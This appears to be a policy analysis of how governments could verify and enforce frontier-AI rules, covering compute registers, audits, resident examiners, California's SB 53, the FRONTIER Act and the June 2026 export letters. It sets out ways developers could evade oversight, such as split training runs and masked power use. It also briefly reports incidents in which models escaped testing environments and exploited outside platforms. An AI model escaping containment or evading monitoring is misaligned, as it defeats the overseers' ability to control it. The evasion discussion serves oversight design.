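A developer that could wait an extra month would stay off the register. To cover every run of up to six months, the threshold would have to drop to about 1.6 × 10^19, a sixth of the bill's figure. Many more data centres would then have to report, including some that only run finished models for customers.

The bill also didn't specify which number format to use when counting a cluster's operations per second. An H100 can do about twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on the 16-bit numbers that developers have mostly used for training. A cluster of 50,000 H100s reaches the threshold in 8-bit operations but only half of it in 16-bit operations. The phrase "theoretical maximum" favours the higher figure, but an owner who wanted to stay off the register would argue for the lower one.

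A developer could also split the run across sites. The bill counted "physically co-located machines", so two distant buildings with 50,000 chips each might both go unreported while together finishing the run in 29 days. Google has already split a run, training Gemini Ultra, its largest model of 2023, across several data centres over its own fast network.

Over a slower link, the sites have to communicate less often. Each site trains its own copy of the model on different text, and the sites combine their changes at intervals. For a model with a trillion weights at two bytes each, each exchange sends two terabytes, which takes 160 seconds at 100 gigabits a second. If a training step takes ten seconds and the sites exchange after every step, the chips spend most of their time waiting. If they exchange every 500 steps, the chips wait 160 seconds for every 5,000 seconds of training, or about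 3% of the time. Google DeepMind showed in 2023 that small models learn nearly as well this way, though that is weak evidence about a frontier model. The bill mentioned machines connected at over 100 gigabits a second, so it might have counted two buildings with a link that fast as one, but not if the link ran at exactly 100.

Officials could add up all the computing power that one company controls, wherever it is. Developers rent much of their capacity, so officials would need figures from cloud providers as well as from owners.

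### Following the chips and the power

A split run still needs the same number of chips, and somebody has to sell or rent them. Under the 2024 bill, sellers and cloud providers would have had to record each foreign customer's name, internet address and beneficial owners (the people who ultimately own or control it), and where the customer would use the product. They would also have had to report customers or transactions that might threaten national security.

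These know-your-customer rules would not have caught an American developer that rented half its chips from each of two providers. They might also have missed some foreign developers, because the bill treated any company organised under American law as American. A foreign group could have set up a Delaware subsidiary and rented chips through it. The requirement to record beneficial owners would have exposed this, but it applied only to customers that already counted as foreign.

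Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) calls for wider know-your-customer measures, scaled to risk. Microsoft is one of the largest cloud providers, so it would have to apply such rules itself.

Sales records also put an upper bound on how much training a company can have done. A company with 5,000 H100s at 40% utilisation would need about 19 months for one run of 10^26 operations. With 60,000, it could perform about 7.6 × 10^26 operations a year, enough for seven such runs. These records can quickly clear most companies, but they can't show whether a company with 60,000 chips trained a frontier model or used them all year to answer customers' questions.

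Electricity use provides a second, rougher check. An H100 with its share of the server and cooling draws about 1.4 kilowatts, so 100,000 of them need 140 megawatts, roughly what 115,000 American homes use on average. A developer has to arrange a supply of that size with a utility long before the chips arrive. Splitting the run across more sites or spreading it over more days makes it stand out less, though the total energy stays at about 100 gigawatt-hours.

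The pattern of a data centre's power use can also help inspectors tell whether it is training a model or serving users. Chips in a training run calculate and pause together, so the building's power draw can jump and dip within seconds. A chatbot's power draw rises and falls over the day with the number of users. However, a developer can smooth out the training pattern with batteries or dummy calculations, and many data centres do both kinds of work at once. Power records are therefore more useful for deciding where to investigate than for establishing what a developer did.

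### Confirming what a cluster computed

Suppose officials know about a cluster, and its owner claims that the largest run there used only 0.8 × 10^26 operations. An inspector could check the claim by repeating parts of the work:

1. During training, the developer saves a copy of the weights at 1,000 equal intervals. It immediately gives the inspector a fingerprint of each copy, a short code that would change if any weight changed.
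2. After training, the inspector picks some intervals at random.
3. For each one, the inspector starts from the saved copy, repeats the training with the same text and settings, and compares the result with the next saved copy.

If a tenth of the intervals are false, 30 checks have a probability of 1 − 0.9^30, or about 96%, of finding at least one of them. Those checks repeat only 3% of the run, but for a run of 10^26 operations, that would still take 1,000 H100s nearly three months. Smaller deceptions are much harder to catch. If 1% of the intervals are false, the same 30 checks find one only about a quarter of the time. Like Rinberg and colleagues' check for hidden weights, the comparison also has to allow for rounding differences between chips.

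An inspector can confirm that a declared run happened by repeating the work, but this does not rule out a second run on the same chips at another time. To rule that out, the inspector has to account for all the cluster's time, either by sampling from everything the owner says it ran or by reading counters in the chips that the owner cannot alter. Manufacturers mostly did not design today's chips to keep such records against their owner's wishes. A company that wanted to prove it had paused training would face the same problem.

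A government can check a domestic company more easily. Large developers log every job on their clusters because chip time is expensive and teams compete for it. An official with the legal power to demand those logs, along with invoices and staff testimony, can usually establish how large a training run was without repeating any of it. The technical methods matter more when the inspector lacks that power or has reason to think the logs are false.

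### Did the developer follow its rules, and are the rules good enough?

Checking safeguards and security is harder because the standard is usually the developer's own. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, finds that the California, New York and Illinois laws centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, all of which start with the developer's own account. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, 2026) argues that outsiders cannot reliably judge whether the leading developers' claims about safety and security are accurate, or whether their practices meet relevant standards.

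ARI's blueprint for a federal law distinguishes compliance assurance, which tests whether a developer follows its published framework, from adequacy assurance, which tests whether the framework is good enough.

Suppose a company called Cedar promises in its framework that a second employee will approve every copy of the model weights. If a manager switches off the approvals to meet a deadline, Cedar fails to comply. The framework also lets 500 employees request copies, far more than most security experts would accept. Cedar can follow that part fully and still protect the weights poorly.

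The table shows how four kinds of check would deal with the two faults.

| Check | Who carries it out | When would it find the missing approvals? | Would it object to 500 employees? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual compliance audit | A firm the developer hires | At the next audit, up to a year later | No |
| Licensed IVO | A private assessor with a government licence | By the next six-monthly report | Yes |
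| Government testing | Federal specialists | Probably never, since they test the model | No |
| Resident examiners | Federal staff based at the company | Within days or weeks | Yes, if they have a standard to apply |

Under the FRONTIER Act, the U.S. House bill, every large frontier developer would have to hire a third party each year to audit whether it had complied with its framework. The auditor would need people with technical expertise in frontier model safety, and neither the auditor nor the developer could have a financial interest in the other.

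An auditor can reach a clear answer at modest cost if there is a definite text to compare with the records. But auditors usually read only a sample, so they can miss unapproved copies that software checking every record would find. If Cedar made 1,000 copies in a year, ten of them without approval, an auditor who read 50 records would have only about a 40% chance of seeing any of the ten.

California's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required annual third-party audits. The law firm ZwillGen lists them among the stricter requirements that SB 53 left out. Legislators also removed the Attorney General's power to write detailed rules under SB 53. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the Department of Technology will instead make recommendations to the legislature. As a result, nobody in California can tighten a vague requirement without a new law.

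The FRONTIER Act would have licensed independent verification organisations (IVOs) assess the very large developers. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, describes a continuing assessment of whether a developer's framework, governance, monitoring and mitigations reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. The commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* calls the proposal "still a visibility bill at heart". That is fair for most developers, but the very large ones would for the first time have their safeguards judged by an outsider as well as by themselves.

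To get a licence, an assessor would submit a plan that sets out its tests and methods, how it would keep them up to date, how it would prescribe corrections and who would do the work. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would then have to find every element of the plan adequate to ensure that the models it assesses reach the acceptable level. That would be hard to certify when so little can yet be measured. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) raises the same difficulty with a rival proposal from OpenAI, whose audits rely on methods and a body of certified assessors that do not yet exist.

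The assessor would lose its licence if it departed seriously from its plan, lost its independence, relied on obsolete methods, or verified models that turned out to be insufficiently safe. In the last case, it could keep the licence by showing that it had identified the weakness and recommended an adequate correction that the developer did not make. This gives assessors a strong reason not to be lenient, but also a reason to recommend every correction they can think of, so that one of them will cover whatever goes wrong. Developers may then struggle to pick out the important recommendations from a long list.

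Federal testers can use secret knowledge of weapons that no private assessor has. But they test the model itself, so they would miss Cedar's faults, which are in how it stores the weights. Testing before release also cannot show whether a company still monitors accounts six months later.

The existing federal testing scheme, under Executive Order 14409, is voluntary, and outsiders cannot judge how well it works because its terms are secret. Gold (2026), in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*, reported in October that members of Congress were still demanding answers about it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects to accepting the results of powerful AI systems on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence", and the same objection applies to this scheme.

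Despite its own large AI interests, Microsoft wants compulsory government testing before release for the models that define the frontier, in addition to the developer's own evaluation and a third party's assessment. Under its proposal, external scrutiny would increase with risk. However, Microsoft also wants governments to build on the standards that industry has already developed.

### Examiners inside the company

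*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned proposal from November, would place federal examiners permanently at the companies that develop the most advanced models. The examiners would have full access to facilities and models and would review safeguards while a model was still in development. They would test whether the safeguards matched the model's risk and protected it from theft and misuse. The proposal limits their work to national security and keeps them out of content moderation and business decisions.

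The idea comes from other industries. Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspectors work at power plants, bank supervisors continuously monitor the largest banks, and Pentagon staff watch weapons production in contractors' factories. In each case the government decided that visiting after something had gone wrong would be too late.

The examiners would also have a common standard to apply. Within six months, federal agencies and the national laboratories would publish a hazard scale for AI, modelled on those for nuclear facilities and for laboratories that handle pathogens. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and each level would have its own required safeguards. Without such a scale, an examiner at Cedar could report that 500 people had access to the weights, but not that this broke any rule. Six months is very little time to write one, and the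 proposal does not specify which agency would employ the examiners or how many there would be.

In ARI's version, a team of resident examiners studies how the company works, and a team of specialists from a national laboratory visits to test its models. In ARI's hypothetical example, a company called Unicorn notifies the government 45 days before it starts using a new model internally, but the resident examiners have already known about the model for months. Each visiting specialist tests for one kind of risk at every covered developer, so the biology specialist can tell whether Unicorn's biology safeguards are weaker than its competitors'.

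Model tests and company audits are both useful. Tests can reveal that a model has crossed a danger threshold and that the company did nothing about it, but only someone who examines the company's records and practices can discover that it never ran the tests it promised.

Inspectors who spend years in one company may come to share its view of what is reasonable, so the nuclear regulator limits how long an inspector stays at one plant. A company may also fail to fix the problems that inspectors find. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, its Federal Reserve supervisors had 31 unresolved findings against it.

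Resident examiners would still do the most to reduce the time a serious fault goes unnoticed. If a lapse is equally likely to begin on any day, an annual audit finds it after six months on average, and a six-monthly assessment after three. A thief can copy a one-terabyte file in much less than three months.

### Whistleblowers and false statements

Employees are the cheapest source of information, and for some violations the only one. A secret training run on two half-sized clusters would need many engineers. If 200 people knew about it and each had a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one did so would be 87%. If only ten of them felt safe enough to report, it would be under 10%. (Real employees influence each other, so these figures are only a guide.)

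California's SB 53 protects fewer whistleblowers than its supporters had wanted. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility. The law's special protections cover employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. At Cedar, a safety manager would qualify, but an engineer who noticed the missing approvals might not.

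California's general whistleblower law would give the engineer some protection, because it covers employees who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of law. SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own framework, so switching off the promised approvals would be a violation. Letting 500 people copy the weights would not be a violation, because the framework allows it. The general law therefore protects employees who report that a developer broke its framework much more than those who report that the framework itself is inadequate.

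SB 53 also requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. The channel may get small faults fixed quickly, but it is of little use when senior managers are the problem. ARI would protect whistleblowers who disclose violations and let their reports trigger an immediate government examination, which California has no examiners to carry out.

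Penalties for false statements make a developer's own reports more useful as evidence. SB 53 forbids any frontier developer to make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not mislead the public about their compliance with their frameworks. The law excuses good-faith statements that were reasonable at the time. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation.

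A developer that knowingly lied in a notice to a federal agency would face more serious consequences, because a general federal statute makes such lies a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. The statute needs no amendment to cover AI, so it would have applied to the quarterly notices in the Commerce Department's 2024 rule as soon as the rule took effect.

Penalties for false statements, like the duty to follow a framework, give companies a reason to be vague. They work best when another rule requires companies to answer specific questions.

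### California's first year

California's law has been in force since January 2026, so it offers the first real evidence on how well such checks work. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, sets out the reasoning behind the law. Legislating too early may entrench rules that do not work, but waiting leaves the public exposed. The law addresses this problem by producing evidence. Developers design their own risk management but must disclose how it works, and public bodies have a way to verify their claims.

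The study, published on 10 November, calls the law a critical first step. It finds that California still has to strengthen the supply of people and organisations able to assess models, make sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for the possibility that AI systems take over AI research entirely. The study also identifies early implementation choices that will shape the law for years, including how detailed frameworks have to be and how officials sort incident reports by urgency.

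SB 53's wording gives a basis for the concern about incidents. The law counts theft of model weights or loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a frontier model without hurting anyone, the developer would not have to report the theft as a critical safety incident. The FRONTIER Act uses nearly the same list of incidents but drops the injury condition.

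A low official count of incidents for 2026, the law's first year, would reveal little about how safely developers behaved. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. Unless those incidents injured somebody or involved serious deception of the developer, the law may not have required developers to report them.

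There is little public evidence on whether developers comply. The first official summaries are required only from January 2027, with the state's Office of Emergency Services covering incident reports and the Attorney General covering whistleblower reports. Both will combine anonymised reports, so readers will probably not be able to tell which developer did what. The Carnegie study is mainly a guide to implementing the law and does not score individual companies.

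The nearest substitute is a set of grades from an advocacy group, the Future of Life Institute. Its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked Anthropic first and gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. But the reviewers graded safety practices in general, so a company can do badly on the index and still comply fully with SB 53, particularly if it commits to little in its framework.

California has already moved towards stronger checks. Newsom recently signed SB 813, which creates a framework for IVOs, and AB 1405, which sets up a state registry of AI auditors and standards for their independence. On 18 November the state's Government Operations Agency, advised by four outside experts, went much further, recommending that the state write baseline standards and require independent testing and verification of developers throughout training, development and deployment. The announcement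 compares the present federal approach to "allowing the fox to guard the henhouse", a criticism that also applies to much of SB 53.

### Who pays, who is qualified and who gets in

Johnson (2026), in *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, reported that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits while lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls. One pitfall, familiar from accounting, is that auditors may depend on income from the companies they audit. The audit firm Arthur Andersen earned $52 million from the energy company Enron in 2000, about half of it for consulting, and approved accounts that hid Enron's debts. The FRONTIER Act would stop an auditor from owning Cedar's shares, but the developer would still choose and pay the auditor, who would hope to be hired again the next year.

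Esther Duflo and three other economists tested a remedy on pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. For a random group of factories, they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other inspectors recheck some readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories polluted less. This is good evidence that it matters how auditors are chosen and paid. The evidence applies better to checking whether AI developers comply with a rule than to judging whether their safeguards are adequate, because a second inspector can measure smoke again, while two honest experts may disagree about whether a safeguard is sufficient.

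ARI proposes something similar in stages. At first the government would carry out every examination. Once there were enough accredited assessors for a given kind of risk, each developer would choose one to work alongside the government. Later the government would assign a second private assessor and continue to do some of the examinations itself. The regulator would notice if the assessor chosen by the developer consistently gave better marks than the assigned one. Private assessors could take over much of the compliance work, but ARI would never let them make the final decision on adequacy. The FRONTIER Act gives them a much larger part in that decision. ARI is right that the government should decide how much risk the public bears, but this will do little good if the government cannot hire people able to make the decision.

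A second difficulty is that, according to ARI, no healthy market of independent assessors exists today. The same few people move between government, research groups and the companies. Since the Carnegie study, one of its writers has joined Anthropic, another has joined the California office that receives incident reports, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. Such moves spread expertise, but an assessor may be judging a former or future employer.

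Checking compliance need not take many people. The 2024 bill would have let its new office hire up to 50 people outside the normal civil service rules on appointment and pay, in addition to ordinary staff and at least one person on loan from each of eight named agencies. With ten frontier developers to check, 50 specialists would allow five per developer, perhaps one each for biology, chemistry, cyberattacks, model behaviour and security. Five people would be enough to ask good questions, but a single resignation would leave one of those subjects uncovered. Special pay, which both the bill and ARI's blueprint provide for, would therefore matter as much as the number of posts.

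The last objection is that giving outsiders access to check compliance could make theft more likely. In the earlier example, 30 employees with access to the weights created a yearly theft risk of about 0.3%. If 50 auditors, assessors, testers and examiners had the same access, the risk would rise to 0.8%. A thief could also learn from their reports exactly which controls were weak.

But most assessors do not need that kind of access. A tester can query the model through restricted software that never releases the weights. An auditor checking whether a second employee approved each copy needs only the approval log. Reports can stay on the company's premises, and the government can vet assessors more thoroughly than a company can vet its own staff. The harder case is ARI's visiting team, which works in an isolated environment under the government's control. If that means moving a copy of the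 weights to a government site, the site has to be at least as secure as the developer's own, or the inspection will make theft easier. Building the environment inside the developer's data centre would avoid the second copy, but the testers would then have to trust equipment owned by the company they are testing.

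## What could a government do with what it learns?

No American statute lets officials delay or block the release of a frontier model because it is dangerous. But in June 2026 the Department of Commerce used export law to restrict two of Anthropic's models so broadly that the company withdrew them worldwide for more than two weeks. OpenAI then limited the launch of its next model at the government's request. Under the two most far-reaching federal bills, Congress would instead define the government's powers in advance, ranging from daily fines to an order to stop training.

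### Choosing the overseer

The senators' April 2024 framework offered Congress four possible overseers: an interagency body, the Department of Commerce, the Department of Energy or a new agency.

The interagency body would be modelled on the committee that reviews foreign purchases of American companies, which has 45 days for a first review and another 45 if it investigates. Such a body suits decisions that involve trade, weapons and intelligence, because each agency brings its own specialists. But the agencies all have other work, and any one of them can delay a decision by disagreeing.

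The Commerce Department already writes technical standards, tests models and enforces export rules, so it could start soonest. It also exists to promote American business, so it may be reluctant to stop a leading product. The Energy Department has scientists who design nuclear weapons and can recognise a dangerous answer from a model, but it has little experience of supervising software companies. A new agency could hire for this one task, but it would take years to build up and could come to depend on the few companies it oversees for staff and information.

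Overseeing the three duties takes different skills. Almost any office with secure files could receive notices of training runs, but judging a weaponisation safeguard takes weapons scientists. Judging security takes people who know how foreign intelligence services break in, most of whom work at the National Security Agency (NSA), which was not one of the four options. Executive Order 14409 has the NSA's director decide which models are covered, and the American AI Security Act would also have the NSA test them. The FRONTIER Act gives nearly all of this work to the Department of Commerce.

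A department's experts don't necessarily make its decisions. By Anthropic's account, researchers at Commerce's testing centre judged both the old and the new safeguards on Fable 5 to be extremely strong, yet the Secretary of Commerce had restricted the model. The FRONTIER Act would also leave the decision with the Secretary, who would have to consult the new Under Secretary for AI Security before issuing an emergency order but would not need the Under Secretary's agreement.

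### Acting on reports without giving orders

A government can use what it learns even if it has no power over the developer. Executive Order 14409 sets up a clearinghouse in which agencies and volunteers from industry look for software flaws, confirm them and coordinate the distribution of patches. The order also directs the civilian cybersecurity agency, CISA, to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI tools to defend themselves, including covered models where appropriate.

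If testers learned in March that a model due out in April could break into widely used hospital software, the clearinghouse could press the software's maker to patch it before the release. This works much less well for biological threats, because nobody can develop and distribute a vaccine in a month.

Officials can also publish some of what they learn. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary would publish a list of registered large developers and, from January 2028, send Congress a yearly summary of safety incidents without company names. The very large developers would have to post their assessors' reports within 30 days, with the sensitive parts blacked out. A bad report might worry customers, insurers and investors, and that could make a company act sooner than a fine would.

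### Fines, corrections and bans

| Instrument | Highest penalty | Power over release | Power over training |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | None | None |
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover, or €15 million if that is more | Commission can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled | None directly |
| Senators' framework (April 2024) | Not specified | Licence before release | None |
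| December 2024 bill | $1 million a day; ten years in prison | 90-day review, then a possible ban | None |
| Executive Order 14409 | None | Up to 30 days of early access, if the developer agrees | None |
| FRONTIER Act | $1 million a day per violation; for defying an emergency order, $10 million a day, or ten years in prison if wilful | Emergency order | Emergency order |

A company with $20 billion in yearly revenue takes in about $55 million a day. A fine of $1 million a day would cost it less than 2% of that, and a fine of $10 million a day would cost it 18%. At $1 million a day, the fines would take 600 days to reach the European maximum for the same company, which would be $600 million. A company that valued an early release highly enough could pay any of these fines. Prison terms are harder to treat as a business expense, because the executives who make the decision would serve them.

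The FRONTIER Act is weakest in the middle of this range, where an official would order a specific correction. Under the U.S. House of Representatives bill, if a licensed assessor tells a very large developer that its biology filter is inadequate, the developer has 14 days to describe what it will do, and the assessor has seven more to give an opinion. The developer must then report to the Under Secretary. None of these steps clearly obliges the developer to fix the filter. The bill does call for rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license", but only assessors hold licences under the bill, so a developer could argue that those rules do not bind it. If the danger is serious but not imminent, officials may be able to do little more than publicise the problem.

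The European Commission has the missing power. It can require a developer to reduce a serious systemic risk, and can fine it for refusing.

### How Executive Order 14409 has worked

The order gives officials very little formal power. Besides granting the 30 days of early access, a developer may work with the government to choose the trusted partners who receive the model next. The order sets no penalty for declining, and it gives officials no power to require changes if they dislike what they find.

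The order's licensing clause is narrower than many accounts suggest. It provides that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a compulsory licence or clearance. It does not forbid one under another law, and a later clause preserves the agencies' existing legal powers. Commerce therefore did not breach the order's text when it restricted Anthropic's models ten days later, though it plainly departed from the policy it described.

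Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, reported that, at the administration's request, OpenAI limited its 26 June preview of GPT-5.6 to partners the government had approved. The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July. The wait lasted only 12 days, but OpenAI had planned an open release, and no law required it to wait for approval.

The voluntary framework did not exist then. A White House official confirmed on 3 August that it was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, notes that only the participating companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia, would see it. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how many models the government has examined since, how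 long the examinations took or whether it asked for changes.

In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner, who runs technology policy at the progressive think tank, argues that this is licensing in practice because the administration now decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it. He repeated the charge in the legal publication Lawfare in October, when the framework was still secret. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, also criticises the order, describing it as an involuntary preapproval system presented as voluntary.

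What OpenAI did is the strongest evidence for this view. A company that has just watched a competitor lose its two best models has good reason to treat a request as an instruction. The Anthropic case fits the argument less well, because Anthropic had tested Fable 5's safeguards with the government in the weeks before release and was restricted anyway. Still, a developer may conclude that it needs explicit approval, since this informal cooperation gave Anthropic no protection.

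The secrecy also makes favouritism hard to detect. Conner imagines an administration that names one political party a trusted partner before an election, but not the other.

### The June 2026 letters

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. That Friday afternoon, it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's analysis, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required a licence before any foreign person could have access to either model. The requirement applied anywhere in the world, and to Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States.

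Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* says the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood the concern to be the bypass that Amazon researchers had reported. It objected that a general standard of recalling products over one narrow bypass would stop nearly all new releases.

A second letter, on 26 June, let certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5, but did not mention Fable 5. Lutnick wrote that work with the government had "yielded significant progress", but Wingrove and Metz found it unclear what Anthropic had been required to do. A third letter, on 30 June, ended the licence requirement for both models. Lutnick's public explanation was that the government had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026). Other developers could not tell from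 that word what they would have to do to avoid the same treatment.

Commerce has long sent private letters of this type, known as "is informed" letters, to tell an individual company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department has used them fairly regularly for chips and chip-making equipment going to specific buyers in China. No earlier letter was known to cover all foreigners.

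The June letter cited a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It also cited a regulation for cases in which an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the concern about military intelligence a factual basis. But the risk that Russian intelligence might use a model does not obviously justify a licence requirement that also covers users such as a Canadian accountant.

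The larger legal question is whether using a model counts as exporting it. Someone who asks Fable 5 a question receives an answer, but the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. In three published opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress is considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that legislators think it lacks that power now.

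Commerce's best reply is probably that a foreign company can copy a model's abilities by collecting its answers (distillation), so access gives away part of the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing because the export rules do not treat giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program as an export, even though an engineer can, with difficulty, work backwards from it to the source code. By the same reasoning, the mere possibility of distillation should not make a chatbot's answer an export.

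No court has settled the matter, so the department can use the same theory again. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its authority. It dropped the case after access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, from Spencer Fane, the firm that represented it.

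Acting within days counts in the government's favour, because a slower process could have done real harm if the bypass had been as dangerous as officials feared. The evidence that has come out since does not support that fear. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, found that the reports the administration relied on described abilities already available in older, open-source and Chinese models.

Some people suspected a motive other than security. The Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, after a dispute over military uses of its models. Adam Thierer of the libertarian R Street Institute, quoted in the institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026), thought the administration's priorities had shifted to "first and foremost taking down Anthropic". The limits on GPT-5.6 count against the simplest version of this theory,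 because OpenAI had no such dispute, but the dispute may still have affected how harshly the government treated Anthropic.

### The earlier rule on exporting weights

The Biden administration had tried a more conventional use of the same law. In January 2025 Commerce issued the AI Diffusion Rule, best known for limiting chip exports, which also required a licence to export the weights of the most powerful closed models. In May 2025, before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, which it said would have stifled American innovation. The rule has no effect in practice. The Harvard Law Review essay treats it as rescinded, while Mayer Brown says only that the administration does not enforce it.

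| | January 2025 rule | June 2026 letters |
|---|---|---|
| What they controlled | Weights of closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more | Two named models |
| What needed a licence | Sending the weights abroad or giving them to a foreign person | That, and letting a foreign person use the model |
| Who had to comply | Every exporter | Anthropic |
| Could companies prepare? | Yes, the rule was public | No |
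| Result | Never enforced | Withdrawn after 18 days |

The rule had a stronger legal basis than the letters, since whoever receives the weights receives the technology. It also fitted the duty to prevent theft better. Requiring a licence does not directly stop a thief, but a developer that needs one to store weights in a foreign data centre has to consider whether the site is secure. The letters cut off ordinary users without making the weights harder to steal.

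Commerce could still write a general rule for dangerous models. Mayer Brown suggests using a temporary category that the export regulations already provide for new technologies, and publishing technical limits so that every developer can tell whether the rule covers its models.

### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act appeared three weeks after the controls ended. Its emergency section would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning a catastrophic risk, as the bill defines it, that is already present or impending.

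The Secretary would begin with a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary judgement. Before the order was issued, the developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too imminent to allow it. The table shows the longest this process could take before any renewal.

| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | Secretary serves the provisional order, which binds the developer at once |
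| 10 | Last day for the developer to ask for a hearing |
| 40 | Secretary must decide, after showing adequate evidence for the order |
| 45 | Provisional order lapses unless a final order has replaced it |
| 135 | Final order lapses if the Secretary issued it on day 45 and does not renew it |

A final order would require a written finding with its factual basis. The Secretary could renew the order for 90 days at a time, without limit, but would need a new finding each time. The order would have to state the conditions for ending it, which Anthropic's letter did not do, and the Secretary would have to notify Congress within three days.

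The developer could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, under the usual test of whether the agency acted arbitrarily or unlawfully. It could not challenge a provisional order there, except by claiming that the law or the Secretary's authority is unconstitutional. The June controls lasted 18 days, so if they had been imposed by a provisional order, they would have ended before a court could assess the evidence. The bill limits this weakness to about six weeks by barring a second provisional order on the same facts, though that is still a long time in this industry.

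The bill would make these orders the only way for anyone in the federal government, "including the President", to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. This looks like a direct response to the June letter, but an administration might get round it. That letter was based on the danger that foreign military intelligence might use the models. A future Secretary could cite the same danger, avoid the words "catastrophic risk" and argue that the limit does not apply. Congress could close this gap by extending the limit to any restriction based on what a model can do.

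The power to stop development is the strongest in any of the American proposals, and the government would have the least information to guide its use. The bill doesn't require developers to give notice of planned training runs, so the Secretary would have to learn of a dangerous run from an incident report, a quarterly summary of internal use or an assessor, who must report an imminent risk within 72 hours. The drafting problem that affects theft reports applies here too, since a developer could argue that the Secretary has no power to stop a run until it crosses the compute threshold.

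An order would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so a developer could not evade a ban by distilling the model into a new one.

### Which state laws would survive

The FRONTIER Act would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning outside audits, incident reporting, or disclosure about catastrophic risk.

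| State rule | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Duty to publish a safety framework | Displaced |
| Compulsory outside audit, as in Illinois | Displaced |
| Incident reports to a state office | Displaced |
| State approval before release | Displaced |
| Protection for employees who report dangers | Probably survives |
| A fixed security standard for model weights | Perhaps survives |
| Child-safety rules for chatbots | Survives |
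| Rules for the state's own use of AI | Survives |

The security standard is the odd entry. A state law that only required a second employee to approve every copy of the weights would involve no disclosure, audit or incident report. Read literally, the bill would remove California's mild duty on developers to publish their security rules, but might let California impose a much stricter duty to follow rules written by the state.

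The word "new" is also ambiguous. It could mean only obligations that states create after the Act passes, which would spare the three existing laws. But the ban covers enforcing such laws as well as adopting them, which suggests that it applies to existing laws too. Lawyers would certainly litigate this, probably starting with SB 53.

A state attorney general who opted in to receiving incident reports could also sue for the federal penalties, but would have to step aside if the U.S. Attorney General sued over the same violation.

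### Should review before release be compulsory?

What happened in June has become the main argument for compulsory review. The argument is that if officials will step in anyway when a model frightens them, they should do so under a law with standards, deadlines and a right of appeal. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the present arrangement "the worst version" of licensing, because it is arbitrary and comes after release. A recall is also more disruptive than a delay, because customers who have built a model into their work lose it overnight, as Fable 5's customers did.

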